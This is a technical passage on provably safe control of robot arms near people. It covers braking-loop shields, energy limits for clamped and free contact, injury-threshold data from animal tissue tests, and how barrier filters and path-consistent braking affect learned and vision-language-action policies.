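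Frequent checks also leave the policy more freedom. Some earlier methods sorted actions into safe and unsafe before the policy chose one. If a worker's arm lies across the path, such a method forbids the motion for the whole 200 ms, even if the arm is gone after 50 ms. With the loop, the policy can choose any goal, and the robot moves as far towards it as the current positions allow.

Each motion ends at rest, so a robot that reached its goal before the next decision would keep stopping for no reason. Thumm and Althoff avoided this by letting the policy set goals up to 0.4 rad away, which is the farthest a joint moving at up to 2 rad/s can travel in the 200 ms between decisions.

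### The first use with reinforcement learning

Thumm and Althoff describe their system as the first provably safe use of deep reinforcement learning to control a robot arm near people. They tested it in simulation with a six-joint arm on a desk. A simulated person, following a motion-capture recording, walked up and used a wrench. The person's position and starting time varied slightly between episodes. The policy received the positions of the person's wrists and head relative to the gripper. They trained it for 6,000 episodes, once with the shield and once without.

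In the first task, the arm had to reach random goals. Without the shield, it hit the person in about 20% of episodes. With the shield, it never hit the person while moving. Both versions eventually reached about 65% of the goals, although the unshielded policy learned slightly faster. About 10% of the shielded episodes ended when the person walked into the stationary arm. In the remaining 25%, the arm ran out of time, mostly because the person blocked the way to the goal.

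For the second task, Thumm and Althoff placed the start and the goal so that the shortest path led through the person, and the arm had to go around them or wait until they left the table. The unshielded policy collided in nearly every episode during the first half of training and in about 25% during the second half, and it never learned to reach the goal reliably. The shield prevented all these collisions, and the policy learned to move around the person. A likely reason for the difference is that a collision ended the episode. The unshielded policy therefore had little training data from beyond the person, while the shielded one could stop, wait and try something else.

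The 25% shouldn't be taken as typical of unshielded policies, because the reward in this comparison gave the policy only a weak incentive to avoid people. Thumm and Althoff also tried more frequent decisions and a large penalty for collisions, but neither improved the training. The shield's clean record was expected from the proof, so it mainly shows that the program works as it should. It can't show whether the proof's assumptions hold in a workshop, because the simulated person repeated one recording without reacting to the robot, and the simulator supplied the person's position.

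Later work ran the loop on real robots. For example, in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) ran it 1,000 times a second alongside policies learned from demonstrations, while an arm took blocks from a person's hand or put a fork in their mouth.

### Machine-checked monitors

The induction proof shows that the method is correct, but it doesn't cover the code of Thumm and Althoff's shield, which is an ordinary C++ program. A programmer might still write "less than" for "greater than" or forget one of the cases.

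*LeanSafeHRC* closes this gap for a much simpler kind of monitor, written in Lean 4, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The theorems are about the same code that runs, so nobody has to show separately that the program matches the proof.

In each cycle the monitor receives the distance to the person, the robot's speed, the contact force, whether anyone is present and whether there is an emergency signal. An engineer sets the warning distance, stop distance, maximum speed and maximum force. The distance to the person determines a basic risk level. Excessive speed raises it to at least "warning", excessive force raises it to at least "danger", and an emergency signal sets it to the highest level. A proof checked in Lean shows that these extra conditions can never lower the risk level.

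The main theorems hold for every combination of limits and measurements. They confirm that the monitor always follows the rule described at the beginning and picks the least restrictive permitted action. They also confirm that it lets the robot continue without restriction only when the risk level is "safe":

$$\text{action} = \text{continue} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{risk} = \text{safe}$$

Tests can confirm these properties only for the cases tested. *LeanSafeHRC* includes seven such cases, from an empty workspace to an emergency, and the monitor selected the intended action in all of them.

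But in these theorems "safe" only means that the measurements are within the engineer's limits. If the engineer enters a stop distance of 1 mm, every theorem still holds, but the robot stops far too late. The monitor also checks each moment separately, with no model of how the robot brakes or how far a person can move in the meantime, so the proofs don't show that the robot will stop in time. The formal model also leaves out sensor reading, and the monitor has not yet run on a physical robot or with live sensor data.

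Machine-checking the braking loop would require writing the capsules, the timing and the braking formulas in Lean too. That would be much more work, but the proof would cover both the method and its code. The top speed of a human hand, a camera's largest error and the strength of the brakes would still be assumptions in the proof, because only measurements can establish them.

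## Allowing slow contact instead of a full stop

The braking loop stops the arm before anyone can touch it, so a person working within its reach stops it repeatedly. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, argue that a system that only avoids contact may halt or withdraw so often that meaningful collaboration becomes impossible. They still consider separation and speed limits essential, but also want robots to limit the harm from intended or unavoidable contact.

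Power and force limiting is the operating mode that permits this. SARA shield, which Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues describe in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, turns it into a rule that a computer can check. For every robot link $i$, every body part $j$ and every moment $t$,

$$\mathcal{O}_i^{\text{robot}}(t) \cap \mathcal{O}_j^{\text{person}}(t) = \varnothing \quad \text{or} \quad E_i(t) \le E_{ij}^{\max}$$

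Either the link and the body part can't touch, or the link's kinetic energy $E_i$ is below the limit for that kind of contact. The braking loop's second condition was that the robot is standing still, which amounts to an energy limit of zero.

The robot has to be slow enough before it touches anyone. Letting it move normally and stopping it when it detects a contact would be simpler, but the stop would come too late to soften the first impact. If a 4 kg mass clamps a hand whose tissue has a stiffness of 75 N/mm, the force peaks after about 11 ms, while the contact detection that Thumm and colleagues used takes up to 100 ms to react.

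### Clamped and free contact

ISO 10218-2 distinguishes constrained contact, in which the robot clamps a body part against a table, a wall or another of its own links, from unconstrained contact, in which the body part is free to move away. The standard also divides each contact into a transient phase, which covers the first half second and includes the peak force of the impact, and a quasi-static phase, which covers any pressure after that. The quasi-static phase matters mainly for clamping, because a free body part has normally moved away by then.

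A simple model explains why clamping is so much worse. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, treat the robot as a mass $m_R$ moving at speed $v$, the body part as a mass $m_H$ at rest, and the tissue between them as a spring of stiffness $k$. The spring is at its shortest when both masses move at the same speed. By then it has absorbed the energy

$$E_{\text{tissue}} = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{m_R m_H}{m_R + m_H}\, v^2$$

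and it presses on the tissue with a force of $F = \sqrt{2 k E_{\text{tissue}}}$.

A robot with a mass of 4.26 kg moving at 0.48 m/s has 0.49 J of kinetic energy. The standard assigns the human hand a mass of 0.6 kg. If the hand is free, only 0.06 J goes into the tissue, and the rest remains as motion of the robot and the hand. A clamped hand can't move, which corresponds to an infinite hand mass $m_H$, so the tissue has to absorb all 0.49 J, with eight times the energy and almost three times the force of the free case.

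A standing person can't pull a leg away quickly, so the standard gives the thigh the mass of the whole body, 75 kg. In the example, a free thigh would absorb 95% of the robot's energy, nearly as much as a clamped one.

### Why half the robot's mass is a poor estimate

The $m_R$ in this model is the effective mass, meaning the mass that a person would feel in a collision with a given point of the robot in a given direction. ISO/TS 15066 estimates it as half the mass of all the moving parts plus the load. The exact value depends on the arm's pose and on the direction $u$ of the collision:

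$$m_u = \frac{1}{u^\top J M^{-1} J^\top u}$$

Here $M$ is the matrix of the arm's inertia at its joints, and $J$ is the matrix that converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point.

One of the simplest robot arms is a uniform 12 kg rod swinging about a hinge at one end. The effective mass at its tip is 4 kg, a third of the rod's mass, when the tip hits something squarely, and 8 kg when it strikes at 45° to its direction of travel. The half-mass rule gives 6 kg in both cases. If the tip moves at 1 m/s, the actual energy is 2 J either way, because the angled collision has twice the effective mass but half the squared speed. The half-mass rule gives 3 J for the square hit, which is too cautious, and 1.5 J for the angled one, which isn't cautious enough.

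The same happens with real arms. For a Franka Panda, a light seven-joint arm, Zanella and colleagues compared the half-mass estimate of 5.5 kg with exact values for many poses and directions. In free contact, the estimate lowered the permitted speed by an average of 10% for the hand, 30% for the face and 43% for the chest. In poses where the effective mass exceeds 5.5 kg, a robot limited by this estimate can hit too hard.

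The exact formula requires the direction of the collision, which a shield can't know in advance. SARA shield avoids this problem by limiting energy. For a contact with link $i$, it computes the total kinetic energy the arm would have if only the joints up to that link were moving. The energy in any single direction can't exceed this total, so the shield doesn't underestimate it, wherever and however the link strikes. *Adaptive PD Gains for Energy-Conscious Control in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes energy limits as generally less conservative than limits on force or speed.

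### How SARA shield decides

SARA shield is easy to confuse with SaRA, the program that computes the space a person and a robot could occupy. As the code page, TUMcps' *SARA shield*, explains, the shield uses SaRA for that step and adds the decisions about motion. It runs the braking loop, but where that loop only tests for overlap, SARA shield goes through four steps:

1. Find every pair of robot link and body part that could touch before the robot is at rest.
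2. Decide for each pair whether the link could clamp the body part.
3. Look up the energy limit for that body part, type of contact and shape of link or tool.
4. Compare the link's energy with the limit for every interval in which contact is possible.

A failed check seldom leads to a full stop. As the arm slows, its energy falls with the square of its speed, so a new plan soon passes the check. The arm only has to be slow by the time a hand could reach it, so it can still move fast while the hand is some way off.

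Step 2 is the shield's main innovation. Clamping requires a surface to press against, so the shield needs a model of every fixed object nearby, such as the table and the walls. It rules out clamping against an object if the body part cannot reach the object in time, if the gap between the link and the object is wider than the body part, or if the link is moving away from the object. For the width of the body part, the shield uses the 95th percentile of published body measurements.

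The check for moving away has to cover the whole link. An arm can lift its elbow off the table while its gripper swings down onto somebody's hand. Let $n$ be a direction pointing straight out of the surface, $\dot p_1$ the velocity of one end of the link's capsule, $L$ the length of the capsule's segment, $r$ its radius and $\omega$ its rotation. Every point of the link moves away from the surface if

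$$n \cdot \dot p_1 - (r + L)\, \lVert n \times \omega \rVert > 0$$

Suppose one end of a link rises from the table at 0.20 m/s. The segment is 0.40 m long, the radius is 0.06 m, and the link turns at 0.5 rad/s about an axis parallel to the table. The rotation could move the far end down at up to 0.23 m/s, which exceeds 0.20 m/s, so the shield can't rule out clamping. At 0.3 rad/s, the rotation could move the far end down at only 0.14 m/s, so the shield can rule out clamping. The full formula also subtracts allowances for measurement error and for changes in speed during the interval.

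Two hands lying on top of each other are thicker than either one, so checking each hand separately against the gap could give the wrong result. The shield therefore treats body parts that might touch, including those of different people, as one part with the sum of their diameters and the lowest of their energy limits. All these checks took 0.41 ms per cycle on average, compared with 0.15 ms for a version that only prevents contact.

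The proof needs two assumptions beyond those of the braking loop. The first is that the shield's model includes every object that could trap somebody, which is realistic in a factory cell but harder in a kitchen where people move the chairs. The second is that people don't push themselves into a painful contact, which is needed because a hand that hits even a stationary gripper at 1.6 m/s absorbs roughly 0.7 J.

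### What speed the limits permit

Thumm and colleagues took the limits for blunt contact from ISO 10218-2 and those for sharp contact from experiments on animal tissue. The experiments used three metal shapes: a wedge with a straight 90° ridge, an "edge" that is really the pointed corner of a tetrahedron, and a sheet about 1.5 mm thick. The table converts some of the limits into speeds with

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{2E}{m}}$$

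once for an effective mass of 4.26 kg, the value for the arm in their collision tests, and once for 15 kg.

| Contact | Energy limit | Speed at 4.26 kg | Speed at 15 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, blunt | 1.6 J | 0.87 m/s | 0.46 m/s |
| Hand, blunt | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s | 0.26 m/s |
| Face, blunt | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s | 0.12 m/s |
| Free hand, wedge | 2.0 J | 0.97 m/s | 0.52 m/s |
| Free hand, edge | 0.375 J | 0.42 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
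| Clamped hand, edge | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s | 0.05 m/s |

With a pointed tool, the robot can move about four times as fast near a free hand as near one it might clamp. For blunt shapes, the published limits are the same for both types of contact. Under the model above, those limits are stricter than necessary for a free hand, which absorbs only a small part of the energy.

The limits allow the robot to hit a free hand with four times as much energy when it uses a wedge instead of a blunt surface. This is because the blunt limits mark the onset of pain, while the wedge limit marks the onset of skin damage. A contact within the wedge limit may therefore hurt without damaging the skin.

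An engineer declares the shape of the tool when setting up the shield. If a robot running a learned policy then picks up a screwdriver, the limit for a blunt gripper no longer applies. The safe choice is to set the limit for the sharpest object the robot might pick up.

### The flat limit of 0.25 m/s

ISO 10218-2 also has a reduced-speed mode in which, as Thumm and colleagues describe it, any contact counts as safe if the robot moves slower than 0.25 m/s. The rule is attractive because it needs no camera and no model of the arm. But at this speed each kilogram of effective mass has 0.031 J of kinetic energy, and whether contact is harmless depends on the total effective mass and the shape of the part that makes contact.

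At 0.25 m/s, the 4.26 kg arm has 0.13 J of kinetic energy. That is above the limit for the face and almost seven times the limit for a hand clamped by an edge. To stay within the clamping limit at this speed, the arm would need an effective mass below 0.64 kg, which is hardly possible for an industrial arm. Heavy arms can exceed even the limits for blunt contact. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) gives the moving mass of one Universal Robots arm as about 30 kg. With a 5 kg load, its effective mass under the half-mass rule is 20 kg, so it has 0.63 J at 0.25 m/s, above the blunt-contact limit of 0.49 J for the hand.

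Elsewhere the rule slows the robot unnecessarily. The 4.26 kg arm could touch a chest with a blunt surface at more than three times the speed the rule allows. Zanella and colleagues calculated even higher limits for the Panda by taking into account that a free body part recoils. These averaged 1.5 m/s for the chest and 2.2 m/s for the hand, but only 0.22 m/s for the face. If the robot doesn't know which body part it might hit or whether it might clamp that part, it has to assume a clamped face, and with the half-mass estimate its limit falls to 0.10 m/s.

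Beckert and colleagues' second check slows the robot to a chosen speed, such as 0.25 m/s, before an unusually fast person can reach it. This check has the same weakness if the tool is sharp or the arm is heavy.

### Collision tests

Thumm and colleagues tested SARA shield on a Schunk arm, first for clamping. They had the arm press onto a device that measures contact forces and imitates the stiffness of different body parts, and they entered the device's position as the person's. They took five measurements for each combination of five body parts and four tool shapes, and none of the 100 exceeded its limit. After each impact, a force sensor on the arm triggered a reaction that stopped the arm from continuing to press. SARA shield only limits the transient phase of contact, so any robot that uses it also needs such a reaction.

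ISO gives no force limits for sharp shapes, so the researchers calculated force limits for these tools from their own energy limits with $F = \sqrt{2kE}$. The tests therefore show that the shield keeps to its energy limits, but not whether contact would cut a hand.

To test free contact, the researchers had the arm strike a pendulum. A motion-tracking system measured how far the pendulum rose, $\Delta z$, which gives its energy as $m g \Delta z$. They set the shield's limit to five values between 0.1 and 0.7 J and varied the pendulum's mass $m$ from 1.1 to 6.1 kg, roughly the range from a hand to a whole arm. At a limit of 0.55 J, a 4.1 kg pendulum may rise by at most 1.4 cm. In all 145 collisions, the pendulum's energy stayed below the limit.

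This is weaker evidence than it looks. Thumm and colleagues write that the robot's energy can't have exceeded the pendulum's, but energy conservation guarantees only that the pendulum's energy didn't exceed the robot's. The pendulum receives all of the energy only if the masses are equal and the collision is perfectly elastic. With equal masses and no rebound, it receives a quarter. At higher speeds the measured energy was far below the limit, and the researchers suspect that the collisions weren't elastic after all. The robot may therefore have had more energy than the pendulum received. Measuring the arm's speed just before contact would be a more direct check.

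### Doubts about the injury data

Pagliarani and colleagues point out that this kind of guarantee is only as reliable as its models of contact and injury. They add that clamping and sharp tools need separate criteria.

The limits for blunt contact come largely from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until they felt pain. Pain normally begins before injury does, so limits based on it are a cautious starting point for similar people. The study gives little information about children or frail patients, and it did not test impacts from a moving robot. For impacts, ISO/TS 15066 allows at least twice the force in the transient phase, except on the face and skull. The specification describes the data as limited and open to revision, and Thumm and colleagues note that results from later pain studies vary widely.

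Experts also derive different limits from the same standard. For a clamped face, Zanella and colleagues limit a 5.5 kg arm to 0.10 m/s, or about 0.03 J. SARA shield allows 0.11 J, taken from the standard's energy table. A factor of two in the permitted force would explain this roughly fourfold difference, because energy grows with the square of the force. Zanella and colleagues warn that the standard's approach may underestimate the risk of clamping.

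The evidence on sharp tools comes from tests on dead animals. In *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024) dropped weights with the three metal shapes onto pig claws, to stand in for clamped fingers, and onto chicken drumsticks. The wedge cut the pig skin at an average force of 1,279 N and the chicken skin at 93 N. Human skin on the back of the hand is about 2.3 mm thick, which is within the range for pig skin (1 to 6 mm) and thicker than chicken skin (0.6 to 1.5 mm). But slaughterhouses treat pig skin with heat, which toughens it, and SARA shield's limits assume that human skin behaves like the pig claws. The researchers ran only three repetitions per condition and did no statistical analysis.

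They also tested their data on a real arm that pressed tools against pig claws tied to a wall. A screwdriver moving at 0.1 m/s hit the bone 16 times and a circuit board moving at 0.2 m/s hit it 13 times, and neither broke the skin. Sixteen hits without injury are still compatible with a true injury rate of up to 17% (at 95% confidence).

For free contact, Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, mounted pig feet on a pendulum and hit them with a second pendulum 720 times. At speeds of up to 0.5 m/s, the wedge and the sheet caused no cuts. The edge also caused none when the pendulum had the mass of a hand and forearm, but it cut the skin in 17% of tests at these speeds when the pendulum had the mass of a whole arm. SARA shield has lower limits for sharp contact with the upper arm and chest than with the hand, but these limits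 also come from the pig-foot tests.

In these tests the metal struck the skin at right angles. Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, repeated them at an angle, so that the metal slid along the skin. Across 1,080 collisions, 19% of those at 70° and 11% of those at 45° caused an injury. The skin tolerated more than twice as much energy as in a perpendicular hit, which suggests that SARA shield's limits for free hands are also cautious enough for glancing contact.

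Even these newer thresholds are set at the 5th percentile of the energies that caused an injury, so some injuries occur below them. The threshold for the edge is 0.78 J, barely above the lowest energy in the experiment, which was about 0.7 J. The researchers call for tests with weaker impacts. They expect human skin to tolerate no more than pig skin does, so the true limits for people may be lower.

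## How braking and steering affect a learned policy

Every intervention by a shield changes the arm's position, speed or both. A conventional motion program can easily return to its planned path afterward because it stores that path. A learned policy stores no path, and people usually record its training demonstrations without a shield, so an intervention can easily put the arm in a state that the demonstrations don't cover.

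For example, suppose a policy learned to carry a block to a box from 50 demonstrations, and in all of them the gripper crossed the table within 5 cm of the same line. If a shield pushes the arm 15 cm aside to avoid a hand, the wrist camera shows a part of the table that was not in the demonstrations, and the combination of joint angles is new too. The policy's next motion may then be wrong.

*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a mismatch between two distributions. Let $p_0(s)$ be how often a state $s$ occurs in the demonstrations, and $p_S(s)$ how often it occurs when the policy runs with a shield. Training reduces the policy's average error over $p_0$, but the robot's success at work depends on the error over $p_S$.

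When a person is in the way, a shield can brake or steer. Braking along the path keeps the arm in positions familiar from training, but the robot can't continue the task until the person moves. Steering may get the arm past the person, though it may also take the arm into positions the policy wasn't trained on.

### Steering with the smallest possible change

Most shields that steer use a control barrier function, a function $h$ of the robot's state that is positive in the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. For a pair of capsules, Cai and colleagues use the gap between the surfaces minus a margin $\phi$:

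$$h = d - (r_A + r_B + \phi)$$

The filter then requires

$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. In words, the robot may close the gap at a speed of at most $\gamma h$. With $\gamma = 2$ per second, it may approach at 0.20 m/s when $h$ is 0.10 m, but only at 0.04 m/s when $h$ is 0.02 m. If $h$ is already negative, the condition forces the robot to back away.

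The speed at which the gap changes depends on the joint speeds $u$. By the chain rule $\dot h = A u$, where the row of numbers $A$ gives the effect of each joint on the gap. The filter looks for the joint speeds closest to the commanded ones, $u_{\text{ref}}$, that satisfy the condition for every pair $i$ of capsules:

$$\min_u \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u - u_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad A_i u \ge -\gamma h_i$$

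This is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation that standard software solves in about a millisecond at this size. If the command already satisfies every condition, the filter leaves it alone. If it violates a single condition, the solution is

$$u^* = u_{\text{ref}} - A^\top\, \frac{A u_{\text{ref}} + \gamma h}{\lVert A \rVert^2}$$

so the filter changes only the part of the motion that closes the gap.

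A simplified example shows how this differs from braking. A policy moves the gripper towards a person's forearm at 0.40 m/s and sideways at 0.30 m/s. At $h = 0.05$ m and $\gamma = 2$, the gripper may approach at no more than 0.10 m/s. The barrier filter reduces the approach to 0.10 m/s and keeps the sideways speed at 0.30 m/s, so the gripper moves 3 cm sideways for each centimetre it advances. A shield that brakes along the path has to scale both speeds by the same factor, to 0.10 and 0.075 m/s, so the gripper moves 0.75 cm sideways for each centimetre it advances, as the policy intended.

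The filter doesn't plan a detour, though. If the policy commands a motion straight at the forearm, the motion has no sideways part to keep, so the gripper just slows down as it gets closer.

A filter that commands speeds also assumes that the motors can deliver them. If the robot uses the whole allowance, it has to decelerate at $\gamma^2 h$. With $h = 0.10$ m, this is only 0.4 m/s² for $\gamma = 2$, but 10 m/s² for $\gamma = 10$, which a loaded arm may not manage. If somebody approaches at 0.5 m/s in the example above, the gripper has to retreat at 0.40 m/s to satisfy the condition. If they approach faster than the arm can retreat, no command satisfies it.

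Filters differ in how they handle this last case, where they can't find a safe motion. The filter in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* brakes as hard as possible, and the one in *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes an emergency stop. But the filter in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* carries out the policy's original command, so the arm has no protection. The braking loop avoids the problem because the robot always has a verified stop available.

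### Braking along an action chunk

Römer and colleagues built their shield, PACS (path-consistent safety filter), for policies that learn from demonstrations. They ran it mainly with a diffusion policy, a network that starts from random numbers and refines them in several steps into a motion like those in the demonstrations. Such policies output action chunks, which Thumm and Althoff's earlier shield couldn't handle well because it accepted only a single goal where the arm would come to rest. The arm would have to either stop at every point in the chunk or skip most of them and lose the fine detail of the motion.

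PACS turns the chunk into one continuous motion first. On the real robot, it worked as follows:

1. The policy received two camera images and the joint angles and output a chunk of 16 small joint displacements, each meant to last 33 ms.
2. PACS added the first six displacements, one after another, to the current joint angles. This gave a series of waypoints.
3. A planner computed the fastest motion through all the waypoints that respected the arm's limits on speed, acceleration and jerk.
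4. The braking loop checked this motion 1,000 times a second and slowed or stopped the arm along it when necessary.
5. After about 0.2 s, the policy output a new chunk, and PACS planned again from wherever the arm was.

The last step matters after a stop because each plan starts from the arm's current position, so the planned motion can't run ahead of an arm that has been standing still. The proof by induction still applies.

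The computation takes little time. A safety check averaged 0.20 ms, compared with 0.64 ms for the barrier filter in the same study, and a new plan took about 5 ms. The planner can also speed up the work. In a version of the sorting task without a person, the arm averaged 21.7 s with PACS and 25.2 s when the policy's outputs went straight to the motor controller. It succeeded in 93% of runs in both cases.

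### Why the policy should not observe its own speed

Braking keeps the arm on its path, but a stop partway along it can still be unfamiliar to the policy, depending on the policy's inputs. If the inputs are only an image and the joint angles, an arm stopped above the table produces nearly the same input as one moving through that position. The policy then outputs the same next motion, and the arm resumes its work when the way is clear.

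Adding joint speeds to the input changes this. Suppose the arm always crossed the middle of the table at 0.5 rad/s in the demonstrations. If it stops there, the input combines a position and a speed that never occurred together in training. In many demonstrations the arm stands still mainly at the end, so the policy may also have learned to associate standing still with the end of the task. It could then stay stopped even after the person has left. A sequence of recent images or positions can cause the same problem because it also contains information about speed.

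Römer and colleagues therefore left speed out of the inputs for the real robot, as many recent vision-language-action models do. They didn't compare the same policy with and without speed, so they haven't measured how much this helps. Their simulated policy received the positions from the last two time steps, which reveal the speed, but it still worked about as well with braking as without. So a policy may tolerate some information about speed, at least when stops are short.

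A pause can also cause harm by interrupting the task. An arm that stops while pouring a drink keeps pouring, and one that stops while throwing a part drops it. Leaving speed out of the policy's inputs doesn't help, because the world keeps changing while the arm is stopped.

### PACS against a barrier filter

Römer and colleagues first compared the shields in simulation on three standard tasks: lifting a cube, putting a can in a bin and fitting a square nut onto a peg. They trained the policy for each task on 200 demonstrations. No people took part. A sphere moved across the tabletop in fixed patterns, and the arm had to avoid it or touch it only gently. The table gives the share of 100 runs in which the robot completed the task.

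| Shield | Cube | Can | Nut | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Braking with single actions, no contact | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Braking with single actions, slow contact allowed | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| PACS, no contact | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| PACS, slow contact allowed | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

The same planner with the shield switched off averaged 0.70, so braking barely lowered the average here. Planning from whole chunks made no difference for the cube, but it was essential for the two tasks that need more precision.

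They then tested a real arm beside a person. Two red and three green blocks lay on the table, and the arm had to put the red ones in a box, without any contact, while the person took the green ones. With PACS, the robot completed 80% of 30 runs, compared with 43% for the barrier filter. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Plots of the gripper's path support the explanation. PACS slowed the arm inside the region that the demonstrations covered, while the barrier filter often pushed it out. The policy did not always recover, and when it did, it usually took a few seconds.

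In the contact tasks, PACS allowed the robot to touch the person only gently. The robot took blocks from a person's moving hand in 97% of runs with the diffusion policy and in 80% with SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model. The counted runs of the fork task used a printed mouth, and the robot put the fork in and pulled it out again in 63% of them. Römer and colleagues did not try the barrier filter on these tasks because it is better suited to work without contact.

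Both comparisons favour braking because the obstacle moved out of the way by itself. The sphere kept moving, and the person withdrew their hand after taking a block. Römer and colleagues also compared PACS with only one barrier filter, and the success rate of 0.04 may partly reflect how poorly that filter suited these tasks.

### When the person stays in the way

A robot that steers around a person doesn't have to wait for them to move. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* gives an idea of how much time this can save. In simulation, an industrial arm repeated a pick-and-place motion for 15,000 seconds next to a recorded human movement. The arm followed a planned path rather than a learned policy.

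The barrier in this filter is not the current distance but the smallest distance that would occur if the robot braked now, minus a minimum of 0.25 m. To predict it, the filter uses the person's measured speed and acceleration. The study compared three controllers:

| Controller | Laps completed | Waypoints reached |
|---|---|---|
| Braking on the path | 41 | 100% |
| Free steering | 994 | 62.9% |
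| Slowing and steering within a tube | 789 | 92.9% |

The braking robot needed about six minutes per lap, while the steering ones needed 15 to 19 seconds. But the freely steering arm missed more than a third of its waypoints, and in a pick-and-place job a missed waypoint can mean a part left behind. It also swung into the operator's workspace during evasive movements. The third controller limits how far each joint can stray from the path and slows down when steering isn't enough. This reduced the average deviation in simulation from 3.8 to 1.4 cm.

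The difference between 41 and 789 laps comes from how the controllers predicted the person's motion as well as from steering. The braking controller assumed that the person was always approaching at 1.6 m/s. Combined with its other settings, this meant the robot had to stand still whenever somebody was within 0.49 m. The barrier filter used the person's measured speed instead. If the person stood still at that distance, this prediction would allow the arm to approach at up to about 0.78 m/s. A robot that brakes on its path but uses the measured speed would probably also complete far more than 41 laps.

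This milder assumption weakens the protection. In a test on a real arm with live camera tracking of a person, the predicted distance sometimes fell below the minimum while the arm was still moving towards them. The person had approached faster than predicted, and the arm couldn't reverse at once. The study suggests increasing the minimum distance, which would slow the robot down again.

For a learned policy, a tube as wide as the spread of the demonstrations would be a natural compromise between braking and steering. This experiment can't show whether it works, because a planned path is still valid after the arm has left it.

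### Steering vision-language-action models

Several groups have added barrier filters to pretrained vision-language-action models and tested them mostly on SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which an arm handles household objects near an obstacle. Park and colleagues added moving obstacles to the benchmark, as did *Multi-Link Safety Filtering*. None of these tests includes simulated people.

The multi-link filter encloses the gripper, wrist and forearm in five ellipsoids and the obstacle in another. It tracks the obstacle by following small patches of the camera image. When the obstacle stood still, guarding the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 31.3% to 25.2%.

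A filter also has to identify the object the robot is supposed to touch. Park and colleagues do this using the policy itself. They found that one attention head, a small part of the network, puts most of its weight on the part of the image showing the object the arm is about to reach for. At each step, the filter exempts that object and treats all the others as obstacles. If no object stands out clearly, it exempts none. The filter protects only the gripper.

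Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, protect the whole arm and whatever it is holding. Instead of fitting a shape around each obstacle, they divide the space around the robot into small cells, mark the occupied ones and compute the barrier by solving Poisson's equation in the free space:

$$\nabla^2 h = f, \qquad f < 0, \qquad h = 0 \text{ on every obstacle surface}$$

The solution is positive everywhere in free space and falls smoothly to zero at the obstacles, so its slope gives the filter a direction away from them. The filter applies the barrier condition to hundreds of points on the surfaces of the arm and the held object. A fine grid is accurate but slow. Each update took 262 ms with 1 cm cells throughout, but 8.5 ms with 3 cm cells overall and 1 cm cells only around the task.

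All three studies used the same policy, π0.5. The table shows the results without and with each filter. The figures for Park and colleagues are averages over the benchmark's four groups of tasks.

| Filter | Obstacles | Collisions | Tasks completed | Completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-link filter | Moving in five of six conditions | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% | 29.4% → 50.4% |
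| Park and colleagues | Moving | 76.3% → 26.9% | 69.4% → 69.1% | 21.4% → 55.8% |
| VLPSA | Stationary | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% | 18.3% → 52.1% |

The studies count collisions differently, so the rows aren't directly comparable. But in each study, steering left the share of completed tasks about the same or raised it slightly, which is very different from the 0.04 in Römer and colleagues' simulation. One likely reason is that collisions also spoil tasks, for example when the arm knocks the obstacle into the object it needs, so avoiding them makes up for the failures that steering causes. A large model trained on many kinds of data may also cope with an unusual position better than a small policy trained on a single task.

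Results for different types of task vary widely around the averages. In Park and colleagues' tests with moving obstacles, the completion rate fell from 86.5% to 66.5% in tasks that vary the layout, but rose from 48.5% to 78.5% in tasks that vary the object. With VLPSA, it fell from 49.5% to 39.0% in the tasks that vary the object. Wilkinson and colleagues describe typical failures in these tasks. The filter pushes the arm off its path, and the policy then keeps directing the arm to pick up an object that the filter prevents it from touching. Other tasks fail because the arm needs a detour longer than the policy's planning horizon.

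In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering*'s tests with stationary obstacles, the filter mostly turned failures with a collision into failures without one. The share of episodes in which the arm avoided the obstacle but failed the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9%, while the total share of failed tasks changed little, from 40.0% without the filter to 38.4% with it.

Action chunks cause part of the remaining trouble. In that study, the policy output ten relative movements at a time, enough for half a second. If the filter pushes the arm 5 cm to the left during the first movement, the other nine start from the wrong place, and the policy gets no new image until the chunk ends. VLPSA treats the chunk as a path and pulls the gripper back towards it as soon as there is room. The multi-link study suggests feeding the corrections back into the policy but does not test this.

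There is little evidence from real robots. In the multi-link study, a small arm placed objects while somebody carried a bottle or a box across its path. With the filter, the arm touched the carried object in 3 of 16 runs and completed 11 placements, compared with 11 of 16 runs and 13 placements without it. The filter guarded against contact with the carried object but not with the person.

Wilkinson and colleagues did have a person, as well as a ball, repeatedly enter the workspace while an arm put a banana into a bowl. The arm avoided both and completed the task twice in one continuous trial. This was a demonstration, and they did not measure a success rate. They updated their barrier 40 times a second, so a hand moving at 2.0 m/s travels 5 cm between updates, and they note that an obstacle can be too fast for the filter.

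### Preparing the policy for the shield

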